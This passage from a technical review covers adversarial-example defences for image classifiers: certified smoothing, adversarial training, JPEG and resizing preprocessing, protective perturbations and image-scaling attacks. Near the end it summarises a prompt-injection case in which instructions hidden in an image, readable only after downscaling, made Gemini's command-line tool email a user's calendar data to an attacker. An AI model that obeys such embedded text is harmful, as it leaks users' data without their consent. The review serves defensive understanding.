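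They run the diffusion model for one step instead of hundreds. The full process makes sharper pictures, but it often adds details that were not in the original and can lead the classifier to a different class. The table shows their results on 1,000 ImageNet images, for a classifier that is 88.6% accurate without noise. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one shown.

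| Noise σ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The best earlier result at a radius of 0.5 was 57%. The zeros are due to the limited number of samples. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Carlini and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 noisy copies per image. Even if all 10,000 get the same label, this shows only that p_A is at least 0.9993, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. R is then at most 3.2σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25. A larger radius requires more noise, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

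These radii are small for large photographs. An L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by a third of a grey level, and a norm of 3 changes it by about two. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 12.2, which is far outside the guarantee, so Gao and colleagues' successful attacks on smoothed classifiers at that budget do not contradict the proof.

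The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and processed 825 per second, so each certificate took about two minutes. On ImageNet they report 1.5 seconds per noisy image, so 10,000 copies would take about four hours. An operator can predict a class from far fewer copies, but the certificate would be much weaker or there would be none.

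A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts this chance at usually below 0.1% and argues that even that is too high for security-critical uses. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved certified accuracy by training the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors. But according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing still covers only small perturbations and lowers accuracy on clean images.

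### Principal components with a guarantee

Bhagoji and colleagues discarded the minor components in the hope that attackers would need larger perturbations. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, combine a similar projection with randomised smoothing, which gives a provable radius. Their base classifier sees only the projected image:

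f(Π(x + η))

where Π projects onto the r leading components. Noise in n dimensions has a typical length of σ√n, but only about σ√r of it survives the projection. The defender can therefore raise σ by a factor of up to √(n/r) without increasing the noise that reaches the classifier, and R grows in proportion to σ.

For CIFAR-10, the projection kept 200 of the 1,024 components in each colour channel, which allows noise 2.26 times as strong as in the comparison method without it. Half that factor worked best in practice, so the noise was only about 13% stronger. At a radius of 1, both methods could certify at least 35% of images, but clean accuracy was about 65% with the projection and 50% without it. At very small radii, the projection did slightly worse because it discards some useful detail.

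Awasthi and colleagues also convert the L2 guarantee into an L-infinity one. If no value changes by more than ε, the projected perturbation has an L2 norm of at most ε‖Π‖, where

‖Π‖ = the largest L2 norm of Πz over all z whose entries lie between −1 and 1

For a projection Π, an L2 radius of R gives an L-infinity radius of at least R/‖Π‖. Without a projection, ‖Π‖ is √3,072, or 55.4, for a CIFAR-10 image. Computing ‖Π‖ exactly for a given projection is intractable in general, so researchers developed a fast method to find a provable upper bound. They also changed how they choose the components to favour a small ‖Π‖, which reduced the bound to 30.2. An L2 radius of 0.5 then gives an L-infinity radius of 0.017 instead of 0.009.

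However, this L-infinity guarantee limits the change to each DCT coefficient of the image, not to each pixel. It therefore does not cover some changes that are hard to see. For example, brightening one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image by one grey level changes that channel's coefficient for average brightness by 32/255, or about 0.125, which is more than seven times the radius of 0.017. Awasthi and colleagues argue, with examples, that large changes to single coefficients are visible, but this change is a counterexample.

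### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training gives no proof, but it has withstood strong attacks better than any preprocessing defence. It chooses the network's weights θ to minimise the average loss under the worst perturbation within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as normal when the usual ten PGD steps are used to approximate the maximum. After training, the network runs at its normal speed.

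Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests models with a standard set of four attacks. The most robust models were:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
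| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All four date from 2024, as do the newest models in the ranking. They also use MeanSparse, a step applied after training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy has risen from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy with JPEG compression was only 5.2% under the strongest informed attack that Räber and colleagues tried.

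Carlini and colleagues' best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5 is 65.5%, compared with 87.3% for adversarial training. A better attack could lower the 87.3%, whereas the 65.5% holds against every attack within that radius, barring a small chance that a certificate is wrong. The true gap in robustness could therefore be smaller than 22 points, especially if the smoothed classifier resists more attacks than its certificate covers.

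Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90% robust accuracy, however much data and computing power developers use. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original class. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available at the time.

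Tramèr's reduction and Bunzel's figures together give a current standard for judging new detectors. A CIFAR-10 detector with a robust accuracy above 75.3% at 16/255, or above 87.3% at an L2 budget of 1, would imply a better classifier than any in the ranking. On ImageNet, the threshold is 62.1% at 8/255.

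## Compression and resizing in deployed systems

Unlike most robustness benchmarks, deployed systems rarely give the attacker the model's weights and let the model receive exactly the image the attacker made. Many image classifiers accept only one input size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to resize almost every photograph first. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Seeing is Not Believing* that none of the cameras Nvidia recommended for its sample self-driving models produced images of the size the models needed. Social networks also recompress the pictures people upload. Nobody intends these steps as a defence, but they can still disrupt a perturbation, as JPEG compression did to Ran and Zhao's attacks on models that read screenshots.

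### Attackers who can only send queries

An attacker targeting someone else's service can often only submit images and read the predicted labels. Decision-based attacks, such as the boundary attack, need just these labels, but preprocessing makes them less efficient because it turns many different images into the same one. If two images differ only in pixels that the service crops off, the attacker learns nothing from the second query.

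Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how preprocessing affects decision-based attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The table shows the average L2 norm of the perturbations that one of these attacks, HopSkipJump, needed to cause any wrong label, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker accounts for it |
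| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| 16 levels per colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Learned codec (Hyperprior) | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Nearest-neighbour resizing shows where the apparent protection comes from. It copies single pixels from a grid and ignores the rest, so going from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side uses only about one pixel in 21. An attacker unaware of the resizing changes every pixel, which makes the squared norm of the perturbation about 21 times as large as necessary and the norm about 4.6 times as large. This almost exactly matches the increase in the norm from 3.6 to 16.5. The classifier is no harder to fool, since the typical change per pixel is about 2.4 grey levels with or without resizing.

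An attacker who accounted for JPEG needed a smaller perturbation than with no preprocessing. This may be because rounding can enlarge a small change. Compression also damages clean images, which may leave some of them closer to a wrong label. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong class, JPEG made one attack slightly easier and another slightly harder.

An attacker has to know what the preprocessing is to account for it, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that a few hundred queries are often enough to identify it. Their method starts with two nearly identical images on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so that almost any disturbance changes one of the labels. The attacker guesses a preprocessing step, then alters both images in ways that this step would erase. If the labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right.

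The search for preprocessing settings was tested on classifiers from Hugging Face, a public site that hosts models, where most answers could be checked against published settings. Finding a JPEG quality between 50 and 100 took 70 queries on average, and finding a crop took 52. Identifying an unknown resizing step took 632, or about 49 if the attacker considered only common sizes. The attacker can reuse the result in every later attack on the same service, so a service that returns only labels gains little by keeping its JPEG quality secret.

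Attackers who ignored the preprocessing could not make up for it by sending more queries. The perturbations stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, and those of unaware attackers never became as small as those of informed ones. Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that identifying the preprocessing matters more than choosing a stronger attack.

Learned codecs resisted attack better. Across the eight versions tested, an informed attacker still needed a perturbation 1.8 to 4.4 times as large as with no preprocessing. But the attack assumes that applying a preprocessing step twice gives the same result as applying it once, which is not true of these codecs. An attack without that assumption might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

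### When the perturbation protects the picture

Some people add perturbations to their own pictures to stop a face-recognition system from identifying them, to stop an image generator from imitating them, or to make the pictures useless as training data. Compression is then an attack on this protection, applied by someone who wants to use the pictures.

A classifier's operator can change a defence after a new attack appears, but someone who has published a photograph with a protective perturbation cannot change the copies that others have downloaded. Anyone who wants to remove the perturbation can study it for years and try any method invented in the meantime. A protective perturbation therefore needs to withstand adaptive removal even more than an ordinary defence needs to withstand adaptive attacks.

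Unlearnable examples are pictures with a perturbation added to protect them against use in training. The perturbation gives the network an easy clue to each picture's class, so the network learns the clue instead of the content and fails on ordinary pictures that lack it. The usual test is to train a classifier on protected pictures and measure its accuracy on clean ones. Lower accuracy means better protection, and random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%.

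*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested 12 such methods and found that simple compression defeated all of them. Someone removing the protection saves the training pictures as JPEG files or converts them to greyscale, which removes clues carried by colour. On CIFAR-10, this restored accuracy to about 82% on average. The paper also tested perturbations designed with the compression in mind, which were stronger but still did not protect the pictures reliably.

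*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness of earlier methods to their reliance on high frequencies. It trains a small network to generate the perturbations and deletes a random band of frequencies at each training step, so the remaining bands have to be enough to mislead the classifier. Another term in the loss spreads the perturbation across the spectrum. With perturbations limited to 8/255, a classifier trained on the protected pictures scored 9.4%. When the high frequencies were filtered out before training, the classifier scored 10.1%, compared with 57.4% when the pictures were protected by a version of FUSE trained without the random deletions.

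They also combined the filter with JPEG compression. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for FUSE and two earlier methods after training on the processed images.

| JPEG quality | Unprotected | Error-minimising noise | Provably Unlearnable Examples | FUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 87.9% | 25.5% | 23.8% | 11.0% |
| 70 | 87.3% | 62.0% | 27.4% | 18.9% |
| 50 | 86.1% | 69.1% | 31.7% | 25.4% |
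| 20 | 84.4% | 80.3% | 46.0% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 81.9% | 54.8% | 54.6% |

Cai and colleagues describe FUSE's results as close to random guessing across a wide range of qualities, but this is true only near the top of the table. The bottom row matters most because the remover chooses the quality, and going from 90 to 10 lowers accuracy on unprotected pictures by less than six points. In that row, FUSE is no better than one of the older methods, although the remover still loses almost 28 percentage points of accuracy. FUSE did much better on 100 classes of ImageNet, where accuracy stayed below 10% at every quality, compared with 55% to 62% for unprotected pictures.

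The remover in these tests could choose a compression level but did not otherwise adapt to FUSE. Cai and colleagues also tried three specialised removal methods, all designed before FUSE, and the best of them raised accuracy to only 25.1%. Plain JPEG at quality 10 with the filter did better than all three, so the specialised methods are a poor guide to what a determined remover could achieve.

Protection was also much weaker when the remover started with a trained model. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of CLIP's image encoder on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 79.2% before fine-tuning, 90.5% after fine-tuning on clean pictures and 86.2% after fine-tuning on pictures protected by FUSE, so the model still learned from the protected pictures. FUSE also does little damage to someone who has other data, since a protected picture can be expected at most to contribute nothing to training.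 When 90% of the training pictures were protected, accuracy was 82.9%, almost the same as after training on the clean 10% alone.

DreamBooth, a method for fine-tuning image generators, can learn a person's face from four to eight photographs. *MetaCloak-JPEG* aims to prevent this imitation with a protective perturbation, which it computes through a differentiable version of JPEG, beginning at quality 95 and gradually including qualities down to 50. Shin and Song had computed attacks through a differentiable JPEG in 2017, although *MetaCloak-JPEG* claims to be the first to make perturbations survive JPEG in this way.

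The evidence for MetaCloak-JPEG is very preliminary. The experiment used four face images and never trained a DreamBooth model on them. It measured how badly an existing generator removed noise from the protected pictures, on the assumption that a higher error means a worse imitation. MetaCloak-JPEG produced a higher error than PhotoGuard, an earlier protection, at all nine JPEG qualities tested, by 0.125 on average. But the difference was only 0.016 at quality 60, and each average had a standard deviation of about 0.13. Unprotected pictures also had a higher error than PhotoGuard's at five of the nine qualities, so either PhotoGuard had no effect at those qualities or the measurement is too noisy to tell.

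The experiment processed the images only with ordinary JPEG compression at qualities from 50 to 100, nearly the same range that the perturbation was designed for. This is a reasonable model of a social network that recompresses uploads automatically. The results are weak evidence of how well the protection works against someone who wants to remove it and can compress more strongly, convert the picture to greyscale or clean it with a diffusion model.

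### Images that change when they shrink

Resizing can also create a vulnerability that the model itself does not have. When software shrinks a photograph, it computes each new pixel as a weighted average of pixels around one position in the original. In a basic version of bilinear scaling, the average covers only a two-by-two block of pixels, however much the image shrinks. When an image shrinks from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, these positions are about 4.6 pixels apart, so at most 19% of the original pixels affect the result.

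A person looking at the full-sized image mostly sees the other 81%. An attacker who controls the influential pixels can therefore make an image that looks like one thing at full size and another when software shrinks it. Xiao and colleagues made a picture that looked like a sheep to people, but Baidu's image service labelled it a grey wolf with 94% confidence. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft, Aliyun and Tencent, even though they did not disclose how they resized images. Almost all the default scaling methods in three popular machine-learning frameworks were vulnerable.

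Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that this attack does not depend on the model. The shrunken image can be an ordinary photograph of a wolf, so even a classifier that resisted every adversarial example would label it "wolf". For the same reason, a PCA detector or JPEG compression applied after the resizing would not help. The attack can also hide altered pictures in a training set from people who inspect only the full-sized versions.

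Image-scaling attacks work because a few pixels have most of the influence on the scaled image. If the scaling method gives every pixel a similar weight, the attacker has to change so much of the image that people can see it. Developers can therefore choose a method that computes each new pixel by averaging the whole area it replaces. For systems that keep a vulnerable method, Quiring and colleagues propose cleaning the influential pixels before scaling the image. They report that this prevents every variant of the attack, including adaptive ones.

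However, an attacker may not need to hide a whole picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) considers attackers who use only the predicted labels to jointly exploit the scaling step and the classifier's own weaknesses. It found most existing scaling defences ineffective against this combination. The two results are compatible, because fooling a fragile classifier takes a far smaller change than turning a picture of a sheep into one of a wolf. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) could reliably detect attacks that replaced the entire shrunken image, even when the attacker adapted. They also report strong results when only small parts changed, but claim robustness to adaptive attackers only when the entire image is replaced.

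Newer models accept images of many sizes, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes using this step to hide written instructions in images. The text was invisible at full size and became readable to the model after scaling. The attack worked on Genspark, an AI agent, and on several Google products, including Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant, and Gemini's web interface, API and command-line tool.

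In the main demonstration, a user gave Gemini's command-line tool a harmless-looking picture, and hidden text in it made the model email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The scaling step hid the instructions from the user, but the theft also required a configuration that let the model use connected services without asking the user, who would otherwise have had a chance to stop the email.

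Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of downscaling the images. If a system has to transform images, it should show the user the version the model receives, even in command-line tools. The company advises against relying on the least vulnerable scaling algorithm, because implementations differ and the attack is not limited to the common methods. This is more cautious than Quiring and colleagues' advice, and it suits a system with many software components that its operator has not analysed.

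Its strongest recommendation is that text inside an input, especially inside an image, should not be able to trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. This does not depend on how images are scaled, and it also protects against instructions plainly visible in a picture, which no change to the scaling method would stop.

### Official and technical guidance

Official guidance gives input transformations a small role. In the 2025 edition of its adversarial machine learning taxonomy, NIST, the US standards agency, lists three classes of defence that have proved resilient against adversarial examples: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour. JPEG compression and PCA-based detection belong to none of them. NIST also warns that the three classes have drawbacks, including lower accuracy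 and heavy computation.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, is more favourable to input checks. In its entry on input manipulation, it recommends adversarial training, robust models and input validation, which means rejecting inputs with unexpected values or patterns. Such checks can catch malformed files and crude attacks with little overhead, but are much weaker against adaptive attacks.

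Developers can add JPEG compression to a classifier in a few lines of code with the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Its documentation includes a caution about the defence's limitations and cites the paper in which Athalye and colleagues broke it.
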